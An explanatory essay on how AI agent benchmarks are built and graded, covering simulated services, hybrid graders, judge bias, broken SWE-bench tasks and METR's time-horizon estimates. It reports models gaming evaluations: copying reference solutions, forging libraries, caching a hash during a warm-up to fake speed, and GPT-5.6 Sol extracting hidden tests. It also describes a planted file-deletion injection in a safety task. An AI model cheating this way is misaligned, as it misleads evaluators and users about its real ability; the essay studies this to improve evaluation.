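WildClawBench withholds its answer key during a run, but Ding and colleagues have published the tasks and grading code, so an agent with a working browser could in principle find them online. Scripted services without web access prevent this during the run, although a model may still have seen the tasks in training.

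### The same task with real and simulated counterparts

Running the same agent on the same tasks with real services and then with mocks would show how much simulation changes its score. No published study appears to have done this for tools. *MCP-Persona* compared the replies of 14 simulated tools with those in 50 recorded interactions with the real tools, but it did not compare how well agents performed with each.

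*ClawEnvKit* (2026) argues that mocks are good enough because an agent needs the same skills to use a mock that accepts the same calls as the real service and returns replies in the same structure. It names login procedures and changes in real services as the main remaining differences, and says that neither affects the core skills it wants to test. This is plausible for choosing a tool and filling in its inputs, but less convincing for recovering from errors, given the difference *MCP-Persona* found between generic and real error messages. *ClawEnvKit* also notes that its results stay consistent as the number of environments grows, but they could be consistent even if the mocks were too easy.

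*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, using the same agent and grading rules for both. Compared with the 451 people who played the customer, the 31 simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and were less likely to complain when the agent made a mistake. The agent therefore succeeded more often with the simulated users.

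The study also grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the absolute difference in success rate between simulated and real users. For the 16 simulators in its main table, this difference ranged from 9.6 to 22 percentage points. Different groups of real people differed from each other by 8.1 points on the same measure, only slightly less than the best simulator differed from real users.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on τ-bench's moderately difficult retail tasks and worse on hard ones. Subtracting a fixed number of points from a simulated score therefore wouldn't correct it.

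Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, come closest to comparing a whole environment with a simulation of it. They had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo by chat, with a budget of 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many desk lamps as possible. It built two in five shifts. Ahmed and Khalil then used the records to build a simulation in which another instance of the model plays the workers, the shops and the city. In the simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial.

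The two results are not directly comparable. The simulation covers only the first two shifts, and the model used less reasoning effort in it. The real project was attempted only once and had no finished lamp after two shifts. The difficulty is similar partly by design. In an early version of the simulation, an agent taped light strips inside cardboard tubes, and this untested design worked every time. Ahmed and Khalil then made setbacks occur at the rates they had counted in Cairo.

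They also derive a limit on how far a simulated score can be from the real one:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σₜ E[εₜ].

J_real and J_sim are the agent's expected scores in the two environments, and R_max is the highest possible score. εₜ measures how much the simulator's response at step t differs from reality, from 0 (the same distribution of responses) to 1 (no overlap). If the average error is 0.01 per step, the scores could differ by up to 26 points out of 100 over 26 steps. The real difference could be much smaller, and Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate the error per step.

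The formula averages over the situations that this agent reaches. A simulator built from one model's attempt may therefore be less accurate for a model that works differently, which is a problem when comparing the two.

### Keeping the agent's actions inside the test

An agent's mistakes in a simulation have no effect outside it. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents book flights with the wrong credit card, which did no harm because the airline existed only as a test database. But in 2026, misconfigured tests with live internet access reached outside organisations, which is one reason evaluators limit how realistic their tests are.

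ClawBench shows how these restrictions affect the choice of tasks. Its blocking software stopped the final request in every run by the human annotators, without interfering with ordinary browsing. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues had used those same runs to learn which request to block, and an agent might cause harm in some other way, so they say the protection applies only to the final request they identified for each task. They left out tasks that such a block could not make safe, including real payments without a safe stopping point, uncontrolled changes to account settings and work with several irreversible steps. These are probably the tasks users would most want to see an agent tested on before trusting it with them.

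## How hybrid grading turns a run into a score

A hybrid grader combines fixed rules, inspection of the environment and a model judge into one score. WildClawBench uses up to three of these methods on each task. Claw-Eval divides its 300 tasks into 2,159 items that the grader checks separately, about seven per task.

### Fixed rules on files and values

A fixed rule is ordinary code that compares the agent's output with what the task's author expected. Ding and colleagues use rules to check, for example, that a file exists, that a number is accurate or that two files are identical. These checks take almost no computing power and return the same result every time.

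The hard part is anticipating every acceptable answer. One WildClawBench task asks the agent to find the people mentioned in a Chinese emperor's biography on Wikipedia and save the biography section of each person's own article. The grader compares each file with a stored copy, but it ignores reference markers, treats straight and curly quotation marks alike and skips certain headings. If it doesn't allow for some other harmless difference, a correct agent will lose marks.

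Rules also can't assess most kinds of quality. In a task about designing a poster for a briefcase, code can check that the image measures 1080 by 1440 pixels but not whether it looks appealing.

Good rules take a lot of work to write. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) spent an average of 40 hours creating each of the 20 programming tasks in *LongCLI-Bench*, including the requirements, a reference solution and the tests. They wrote the tests from the requirements instead of from their own solution, so that a different correct program could also pass. They kept a task only if the tests of the new requirements failed on the starting code and passed on the reference solution, and the tests of existing features passed on both. A task that meets these conditions can still include a test that rejects some other correct program.

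### The environment and its logs

Sometimes the result of a task is something the agent did or didn't do. In one of WildClawBench's chat tasks, the user wants a complete to-do list based on their recent messages. The grader checks that the list gives current deadlines, not outdated ones, and has no false items taken from newsletters. It also gives credit for calls that list and open the messages. Because the task only involves reading, the grader treats any message the agent sends as a safety failure, which it couldn't detect from the list alone.

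Feng and colleagues inspect programs in a similar way. If the agent has to start a service, their tests check that the service is accepting connections and examine its logs, so a script containing the right start command would not be enough.

Ye and colleagues measured how much a grader misses without this kind of evidence. Claw-Eval's grader uses the record of the run, logs kept by the services and a snapshot of the container taken after the run. A plain model judge missed 44% of the safety violations and 13% of the robustness failures that the full grader found. Safety violations may be harder to see because a forbidden action often leaves no sign in the final output, while a failed recovery tends to leave something missing. The full grader is the reference for both percentages, so they don't account for problems it also missed or for its false alarms.

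Logs exist only for services that someone set up to record them, and they show what an agent did but not why. In one of WildClawBench's safety tasks, the agent has to summarise a Linux book chapter that ends with a hidden instruction to delete the whole file system. An agent that recognises the trap and an agent that never reads the last page will both leave the files alone. The grading criteria therefore also include whether the agent recognised or flagged the suspicious text. This distinguishes the two agents, but one that noticed the instruction and ignored it without comment could lose marks even though the user's files are just as safe.

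Most of the effort in hybrid grading goes into building services that keep usable logs and deciding what to forbid in each task. Claw-Eval has 125 rules about forbidden actions, which cover 86 of its 300 tasks.

### A model judge with a rubric

Reports, images and video clips have no single correct version, so graders often give them to a second model with a rubric, a written list of what to look for. WildClawBench's judge returns a score and an explanation. For the briefcase poster, the criteria include whether the design highlights real details from the product photo and whether the layout looks polished.

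A judge model can accept wording that a fixed rule would reject, but it can also give credit for work that never happened if the agent's report is plausible. It costs money on every run, and the result depends on which model is used. WildClawBench uses GPT 5.4 by default, but Ding and colleagues made the judge a setting in the released software, so two groups can both report a WildClawBench score while using different judges.

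ClawBench applies a fixed rule before its judge, so the judge can't pass a run in which the agent never submitted anything. The *ClawBench Leaderboard* gives two figures for each agent. "Intercepted" is the share of runs whose final web request had the right address and method, and "Reward" is the share that also passed a judge's check of the request's contents. If an agent submits a job application with the wrong phone number, the run could count towards "Intercepted" but not "Reward".

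### Why the answer key arrives last

An agent with a working shell can usually read the files in its container. If the answer key and grading code were among them, the agent might come across the key while searching for its input files, read the code to learn which parts of the task earn marks, or change the code. This is why WildClawBench holds back its grading material until the agent has exited, as does Claw-Eval.

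When Feng and colleagues let agents retry a task after receiving feedback from the grader's tests, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate rose from 16.7% to 55.0%, and GPT-5.3-Codex's rose from 15.0% to 40.0%. Some of the gain may have come from the extra time, since Opus averaged 44 minutes with retries and 18 without. Such feedback is legitimate when the aim is to measure self-correction. But in a test of unaided work, an agent that found the grading code could get a similar advantage without the evaluators noticing.

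### Combining the checks

One of WildClawBench's code tasks uses a simple formula. The task's authors planted bugs in the code of SAM3, a model that finds objects in images, and the agent has to repair it. A supplied script then tests the repaired model on four cases. A case passes if its F1 score is at least 0.8, where

F1 = 2 × (correct detections) / (reported detections + real objects).

The task's score is the number of cases passed divided by the total number of cases.

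Suppose one case contains five real objects. If the repaired model reports five detections and four are correct, F1 is 8/10 = 0.80 and the case passes. One more false detection lowers F1 to 8/11 = 0.73, and the case fails. Suppose an agent's repair passes the other three cases and gets 0.73 on this one. The repair's score depends on the formula as follows.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
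| The task's own rule | 3/4 | 75% |
| The failed case counts double | 3/5 | 60% |
| A case needs only 0.7 to pass | 4/4 | 100% |
| All four cases must pass | 3 of 4 passed | 0% |

The agent's work is the same in every row. None of these rules is obviously wrong, although the last best fits the instruction to fix all the bugs.

In the task-by-task records, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on this task and the other four models scored 0%. GPT 5.4 and MiniMax M2.7 ran out of time, but Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The formula also allows scores of 25%, 50% and 75%, but these may be rare. The planted bugs can affect numerical functions and coordinate conversions that several cases probably share, so one remaining bug could make all four cases fail and leave the run with no partial credit.

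Claw-Eval combines different kinds of check in one formula:

score = safety × (α · completion + β · robustness), with α + β = 1.

Safety multiplies everything else, so a single forbidden action reduces the score to zero. Suppose α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. An agent that completes 90% of the task and recovers from one of two kinds of tool failure scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If it also breaks a safety rule, it scores 0. If safety were instead worth a fifth of a weighted average, the unsafe agent would still score 0.8 × 0.82 ≈ 0.66.

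The gate makes sense when a violation would make the work unacceptable no matter how good the rest is. But it penalizes minor and serious violations equally, and one badly written rule can make a good run fail.

The formula also gave every agent full robustness credit in Claw-Eval's main results, because Ye and colleagues produced them without injected faults, and robustness is 1 when no injected fault occurs. With the illustrative weights, an agent that did no work and broke no rules would score 0.2. A run passes if its score is above 0.75, so a run that broke no rules would pass with a completion score of 0.69.

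LongCLI-Bench would have a similar problem if it averaged its two sets of tests. An agent that changes nothing keeps every existing feature working, so it would get about 50%. DeepSeek-V3.1 would get 62.5%, although it met only a quarter of the new requirements on average. It had the highest share of runs in which all the existing tests still passed, probably because it changed less of the code, as Feng and colleagues suggest. LongCLI-Bench avoids the problem by counting a run as a pass only if it passes every test in both sets. Qwen3-235B-A22B met all the new requirements in eight of its 60 runs but broke existing features in four of those, so only four counted.

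### Partial credit and full completion

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks of five steps. Agent A completes four steps of every task, and agent B finishes five tasks and does nothing on the other five. With partial credit, A scores 80% and B scores 50%. If only finished tasks count, A scores 0% and B still scores 50%.

Which agent is better depends on how the results will be used. A leaves 10 steps undone and B leaves 25, so someone who can easily do the last step of each task would prefer A. Someone who needs to use the results as they are would prefer B, at least if they can tell which five tasks are finished.

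LongCLI-Bench reports both measures. Its step score is the share of a task's sub-steps that the agent completed. The table shows the step score for new requirements and the overall pass rate, both as percentages, for six of the nine models. Each figure is based on 60 runs, three per task.

| Model and harness | Step score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 50.7 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 47.1 | 16.7 |
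| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 44.1 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 42.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Codex | 41.8 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, OpenHands | 25.3 | 5.0 |

The two measures produce almost the same ranking here but give very different impressions of how capable the agents are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max change places, but they differ by only 0.2 points on one measure and one run on the other. The step scores also distinguish between failed runs, which the pass rates do not. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 60 runs, 7 completed between 80% and 99% of the new requirements and 23 completed less than 30%, but the pass rate counts all 30 simply as failures.

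Feng and colleagues conclude that most tasks stall before 30% completion. This is true for the three models in OpenHands, but for only one of the six in Codex and Claude Code. A low step score also doesn't show exactly where the agent went wrong, because a mistake in one step can make later steps that depend on it fail their tests, even when the later work is otherwise correct.

The choice of measure can also change how large an improvement looks. When Claude Opus 4.6 could retry with feedback from the tests, its pass rate rose by 38 points but its step score rose by only 13, so it must already have been doing much of the work on many of the tasks it newly passed. Someone who saw only the pass rates might think feedback had more than tripled the amount of work the agent could do.

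On tests of existing features, by contrast, the models' average step scores were all above 98%, but the models passed every test in only 70% to 88% of runs. One broken feature barely lowers the average, although it may be the first thing a user notices.

WildClawBench's task-by-task records allow several measures to be calculated from the same runs. The table below uses one pass through the 60 tasks for each model, so the averages differ somewhat from the published scores.

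| Model | Average score | Tasks at 50% or more | Tasks above 75% | Tasks at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 54.9% | 36 | 21 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.4% | 33 | 25 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.2% | 21 | 12 | 5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.2% | 19 | 10 | 6 |

GPT 5.4 ranks first on average score and on the number of tasks scoring 50% or more, which is Ding and colleagues' cut-off for analysing failures. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the number of tasks scoring above 75%, which is Claw-Eval's pass mark, and on the number with full marks. GPT 5.4 more often did part of a task, while Opus more often finished it or came close. The differences are only three or four tasks, so another run could reverse some of them, but they show that close rankings can depend on the pass mark.

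Scores on different measures can't be compared. Claude Opus 4.6 earned full marks on 23% of the tasks, and Kimi K2.5 averaged 31% with partial credit. If one report gave the first figure and another gave the second, Kimi would seem to be ahead, although it trails Opus in every column of the table.

Neither counting only perfect runs nor giving partial credit works well for every kind of task. Across the five models, none of the 55 runs on creative tasks earned full marks. Opus scored 99.5% for its notes on a video, which would count as a failure if only perfect work passed. With partial credit, some marks may be very easy to get. On a task about reproducing benchmark results, four of the five models scored exactly 20%, and all four ran up to the time limit or within about 20 seconds of it. A fifth of the marks seems to have gone to something all four could do early on, so a score of 20% on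 that task may mean little.

### How far the judge can be trusted

Ding and colleagues compared GPT 5.4's judgements with those of two human experts. They randomly chose five tasks that need a judge and took one output per task from each of four models, 20 in total. The experts graded blind, using the same rubric as GPT 5.4. GPT 5.4's score was never more than 2.7 points from the average of the two human scores.

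GPT 5.4's scores were close to the human scores. Six of the outputs were easy cases, where everyone gave 0 or everyone gave 100. On the other 14, GPT 5.4 differed from the human average by a mean of 1.4 points, while the two experts differed from each other by a mean of 2.7 and by as much as 7.

The sample is too small to rule out occasional large errors. If GPT 5.4 made an error of more than three points on 19% of such outputs, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 14. Even this calculation assumes that the outputs are independent, but they come from only five tasks and share five rubrics. A rubric that works well for a poster is little evidence that the judge will grade a dubbed video accurately.

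The check may also have included marks that the judge didn't decide. In 18 of the 20 cases, the score listed for GPT 5.4 is the same as the model's score for the whole task in the task-by-task records. If fixed rules decide some of a task's marks and the experts applied them in the same way, agreement on those marks doesn't show how well the judge grades. For example, if rules decide half the marks, a 5-point disagreement on the judged half would appear as only 2.5 points overall.

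GPT 5.4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and its successor, GPT 5.5, came second. The check against human raters gives no sign that GPT 5.4 favoured itself, but it included only five of GPT 5.4's own outputs. GPT 5.4 scored those an average of 0.4 points above the human raters and scored the other 15 outputs almost exactly level with them. The 95% confidence interval for its bias towards itself runs from about −1.9 to +2.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT 5.4 by 1.3 points under OpenClaw, so a bias too small for this check to detect could change their order if it affected most tasks. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal such a bias either, because it would raise the same model's score every time.

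Ye and colleagues tested for the same problem by replacing the judge in Claw-Eval's 38 dialogue tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 normally plays the user and also judges the result. They reran three models with either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT 5.4 in both roles. As the model being tested, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first every time. It led by 2.6 points with Claude as user and judge, 2.6 with GPT 5.4 and 5.3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

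The result is some evidence against a strong bias by Claude towards its own family, since such a bias should have made Claude's lead largest when Claude was the judge. However, the test changed the simulated user and the judge together, so a user who made the task harder for Claude could have offset a biased judge. Claude's lead also doubled when Gemini took both roles, which suggests that the choice of user and judge can matter even without favouritism. The test did not cover Claw-Eval's other tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash judges the open-ended items and is also one of the models evaluated.

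A cleaner test would keep the finished outputs and change only the judge. Suppose A and B are models from different companies, and write q(A, B) for the average score that judge A gives to B's outputs. The combined bias of the two judges towards themselves is then

[q(A, A) − q(A, B)] + [q(B, B) − q(B, A)].

As in the test of whether a model suits its developer's harness, real differences in quality cancel out, and so do differences in how strict the two judges are. A positive total would mean that at least one judge favours its own outputs over the other's, and human ratings could then show which.

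This test needs no new agent runs because Ding and colleagues have already released complete run records for many models, including the files the agents produced. Their software also lets users choose the judge. With several judges and a few hundred outputs, the test would be much more informative than either existing check.

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on its task. Explaining why a long run failed, as Shi and colleagues' judge had to, is harder than scoring a finished poster against a rubric, so good results on poster scoring are not a reason to trust a judge to explain failures.

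## Grading errors and runs that cheat

Both ordinary tests and biased model judges can fail work that does what the task asked, or pass work that doesn't. These faults often go unnoticed until a stronger model or a different harness produces work that the grader's designers did not expect.

### Correct solutions that fail the tests

SWE-bench and its successors use problems that open-source developers have already fixed. They grade an agent's fix with the tests the developer wrote for the original fix. Because the developer had one particular change in mind, the tests may reject a different change that works just as well.

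Tests that can reject correct solutions turned out to be common in SWE-bench Verified, although engineers had screened its 500 problems for such faults in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the problems. OpenAI picked ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features it didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

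One problem is to show Python type hints in the diagrams that the tool pylint draws. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the original developer wrote but the description never mentions. If a working solution lacks a function with that name, the tests crash before they check anything. Another problem is based on a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three faults in one function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

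The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 did not solve consistently, and equals 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. The tests for those problems can clearly be passed, but they could be too lenient, which an audit of failures would not detect.

Strict tests can also favour a model that has seen the original fix in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for, so a model that didn't know about it could write working code and still fail. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows it recalling that Django, the software being fixed, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

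OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to check the 731 public tasks, including models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 of them broken. A separate review of the flagged tasks, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, so the estimate is that about 30% are broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the counts omit any broken ones among them.

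"Broken" here includes tasks whose tests are too weak. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Weak tests help explain how a model could score 80.3% on a benchmark with so many faults. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It could have passed them because the tests were weak, because it made a lucky guess about an unstated requirement, or because it knew the original fix.

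### What SWE-Bench Pro V2 repaired

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released a version with 391 of the 731 tasks repaired and 89 removed, after reviewing the whole set instead of a sample. In the last of three rounds, one audit compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, and another looked at failed runs by strong agents. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the 200 tasks these audits flagged, and a final review covered every task.

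| Fault | Usual effect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction and tests contradict each other | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or container decides the result | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
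| Tests leave part of the work unchecked | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | Varies | 15 | 6 |

The 480 repaired or removed tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but this doesn't mean 66% of the old grades were wrong. For 223 of the tasks, the only specific repair was to the grading files, such as making a script run only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Some of those changes would have affected few grades or none.

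Repairing a task from *vuls*, a security scanner, had a larger effect. The agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac, including one whose name the scanner can't read. Agents reasonably called it "Sample.app" after its folder, but the test required "Sample". No configuration had solved the task. After Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they tried solved it.

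The engineers rewrote an instruction if it could state the missing requirement without giving away the solution, and otherwise removed the task. They did not loosen tests to fit an instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to pass the hidden tests by following the new instruction. This is strong evidence that the new instructions are sufficient. But some instructions now include requirements the agent previously had to guess, so a higher score on V2 than on the original doesn't by itself show that an agent is better.

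### Why the hardest tasks are often broken

Shi and colleagues met the same problem while choosing tasks for Harbor-Index. From 6,627 tasks, they kept 1,311 that three leading models, each run in two harnesses, had solved in at most 6 of 18 total attempts. A model then narrowed these to 307 for human review. Across more than 30 benchmarks, human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

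Four of the candidates came from GAIA2, where events in a simulated environment are supposed to occur while the agent works. Harbor uses an adapter (conversion code) to run tasks from other benchmarks. The GAIA2 adapter never triggered the events the grader was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. These tasks would have looked extremely hard in a table of scores, but the fault was in the conversion. The same tasks may work properly in GAIA2's own software.

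Any audit that starts from failed tasks will find a high proportion of faults, and the proportion rises as agents improve. Suppose a share b of the tasks always fails correct work, and an agent solves a share q of the sound ones. The share of its failures that come from broken tasks is then

b / [b + (1 − b)(1 − q)].

If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, they account for 10% of an agent's failures when it solves half of the sound tasks, 34% when it solves 90% of them, and 84% when it solves 99%. The benchmark is equally faulty in all three cases. So finding that a third of the hardest tasks are broken is a good reason to inspect the last few failures on a benchmark, but it is weak evidence about the other tasks.

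### Faults between the harness and the grader

A harness and a grader can each work properly alone but fail when used together. Dan and colleagues compared three harnesses and found that Pi and OpenCode gave the agent a different copy of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a compiled component with its copy of Node. The grader crashed when it tried to use that component, and the runs counted as failures.

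Thirteen runs are only 0.3% of the 3,852 in those two harnesses, but the differences the study found between harnesses were also small. Kimi K3 solved 11 fewer tasks in Pi than in OpenCode, the only statistically significant difference between harnesses for either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The Node fault caused five of Kimi K3's runs in Pi and two in OpenCode to fail. If all seven would otherwise have passed, the difference would fall to eight tasks. The third harness, mini-swe-agent, had no such failures, so a test in that harness alone would not have revealed the fault.

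The old grader for SWE-Bench Pro also failed some runs because the agent was thorough. One task from *flipt*, a tool for switching software features on and off, changes how a configuration file works, and a correct solution also updates an example file. The hidden tests came with their own edit to that example file. If the agent had already changed it, the grader couldn't install the tests, and the run failed. An agent that left the file out of date would have avoided the conflict. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to conflicts of this kind.

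### CORE-Bench under a new harness

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. In the hard version, the agent must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested many models on it with its own harness, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted results from Claude Code. The team's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists these scores for Claude Opus 4.5.

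| Condition | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 42.2% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code | 77.8% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code, after manual regrading | 95.5% | 42 of 44 |

The team's post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, explains the regrading. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula gives a range of about m ± 5s. If the results are 0.912, 0.914 and 0.916, an answer between about 0.904 and 0.924 passes. But some programs gave exactly the same result every time, which makes s zero, so a correct answer of 0.9140001 would fail against a stored result of 0.914 because of a rounding difference.

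Other questions were vague enough that a reasonable reading led to an answer that was marked wrong. The team marked Opus's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. The scores imply only seven additional passes, so one of the eight had presumably passed already. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, and few got far enough to run into these faults.

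The change of harness added 16 passes before anyone changed the grading, so grading errors can't explain that gain. The team wasn't sure what caused it, but suggested that the newer Claude models might be tuned to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might hinder stronger ones. However, Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, scoring 42.2% compared with 51.1% in CORE-Agent.

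The gap for Opus 4.5 was much smaller on a later version of the benchmark. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected or removed faulty tasks and added ten new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, scoring 100% compared with 92.3% in Claude Code. The old faults may have hurt CORE-Agent more, but the tasks and the models' reasoning settings also changed, so the cause of the smaller gap isn't clear. The harness still mattered after the repairs, since GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex.

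The manual regrading had dealt with correct answers that the grader rejected, so it could only raise the score. Nadgir and colleagues also inspected runs that had passed. Besides 15 errors in the original 45 tasks, they found 20 tasks that allowed a shortcut, such as finding the answer in a saved results file without running the paper's code. Not every agent took these shortcuts, and top scores stayed close to 100% after the repairs. But when the team declared the benchmark solved, nobody could tell from the scores alone how many passes were genuine reproductions.

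### Incorrect work that passes

Weak tests are the simplest way for incorrect work to pass. Another *flipt* task in SWE-Bench Pro requires a cache, a store of recent results that saves the program from fetching them again. The tests covered only error cases, so an agent could pass with a cache that never stored anything and reported no result for every lookup.

An agent can also copy a solution. When tasks allowed internet access, a frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost passes equal 15.6% of the benchmark. Since the model could apparently solve about two-thirds of the tasks without copying, copying doesn't prove that a model can't solve a task. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair cited by Dan and colleagues, blocked such leaks, which turned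 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. The 15 give some idea of how many results change by chance.

Blocking the network led some agents to forge software libraries they could no longer download. When a task needed a library that wasn't installed, Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes altered the copies of libraries stored in its container or invented the records that identify them. Opus 5 and Inkling each fabricated a version of a library. The tests passed because they ran in the same container, but the code would have failed on anyone else's computer.

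Dan and colleagues now save only the agent's changes to the project and grade them in a fresh container, where all these forgeries failed. The old arrangement also allowed much cruder tricks. A scripted agent could get full marks without changing any source code by replacing the program that runs Python with one that just prints "PASSED". A fresh container can't catch a fake library that the agent includes among its changes, so the researchers inspect those changes separately.

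An agent's work can also produce correct output without doing what the grader is meant to measure. Li and colleagues found such a case when they let models reuse lessons from earlier tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had recorded "semantic mocking" as a useful technique. In a later task, it had to speed up SHA-256, a calculation that turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The grader ran the program once as a warm-up and then timed it. Gemini's program saved the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned the saved copy when it was timed. Its best-of-three score rose by 0.620, although the calculation was no faster.

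That one task changed the result of the whole experiment. Over 19 tasks, a rise of 0.620 on one task adds 0.033 to the average, and Gemini's average best-of-three score rose by only 0.003. Without the trick, reusing lessons would have seemed to lower Gemini's average by about 0.03. Timing the program on data it had not seen in the warm-up would have exposed the problem, but checking the fingerprint would not have, because the fingerprint was correct.

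### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment of cheating had a much larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR summarises performance as a time horizon, the length of task on which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the agent runs.

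To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the results of many tasks of different lengths. The curve has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. At t = h, the probability is one half. The estimate is most reliable when the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than h. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

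METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It also says that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

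The horizon then depended on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs by the same model in the same harness. The choice of rule also affects the ranking. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks below it under the first rule and could rank far above it under the third.

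METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure treats Sol as unable to do a task that it might have solved honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do, and puts the estimate far beyond the range that the tasks could test. Leaving the runs out assumes that Sol cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. If it cheated mostly when it was stuck, the remaining runs make it look too capable. Excluding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to the equivalent of more than five years of full-time work.

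METR judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, but it based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Deciding the rule before the runs

Evaluators need to fix and state how they will score disallowed runs before they start, because someone who already knows the results can make a reasonable case for any of the three rules. A developer who wants to advertise its model could argue that a working answer should count however the model got it, and a competitor could argue that cheating should count as failure. METR had fixed and stated its rule beforehand, so 11.3 hours is the figure to compare with its earlier results. The other two figures show how much the result depends on the rule.

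How to score a run that cheats depends on the purpose of the evaluation. For a user who needs honest work, the run has failed. For someone worried about what a model could do at its best, scoring the run as a failure may hide real ability, and it would be better to close the loophole and run the task again. The 351 copied solutions show why a rerun is more informative than rescoring the original runs. Evaluators also have to decide on reruns in advance and apply the decision to every model, or some models will get extra chances.

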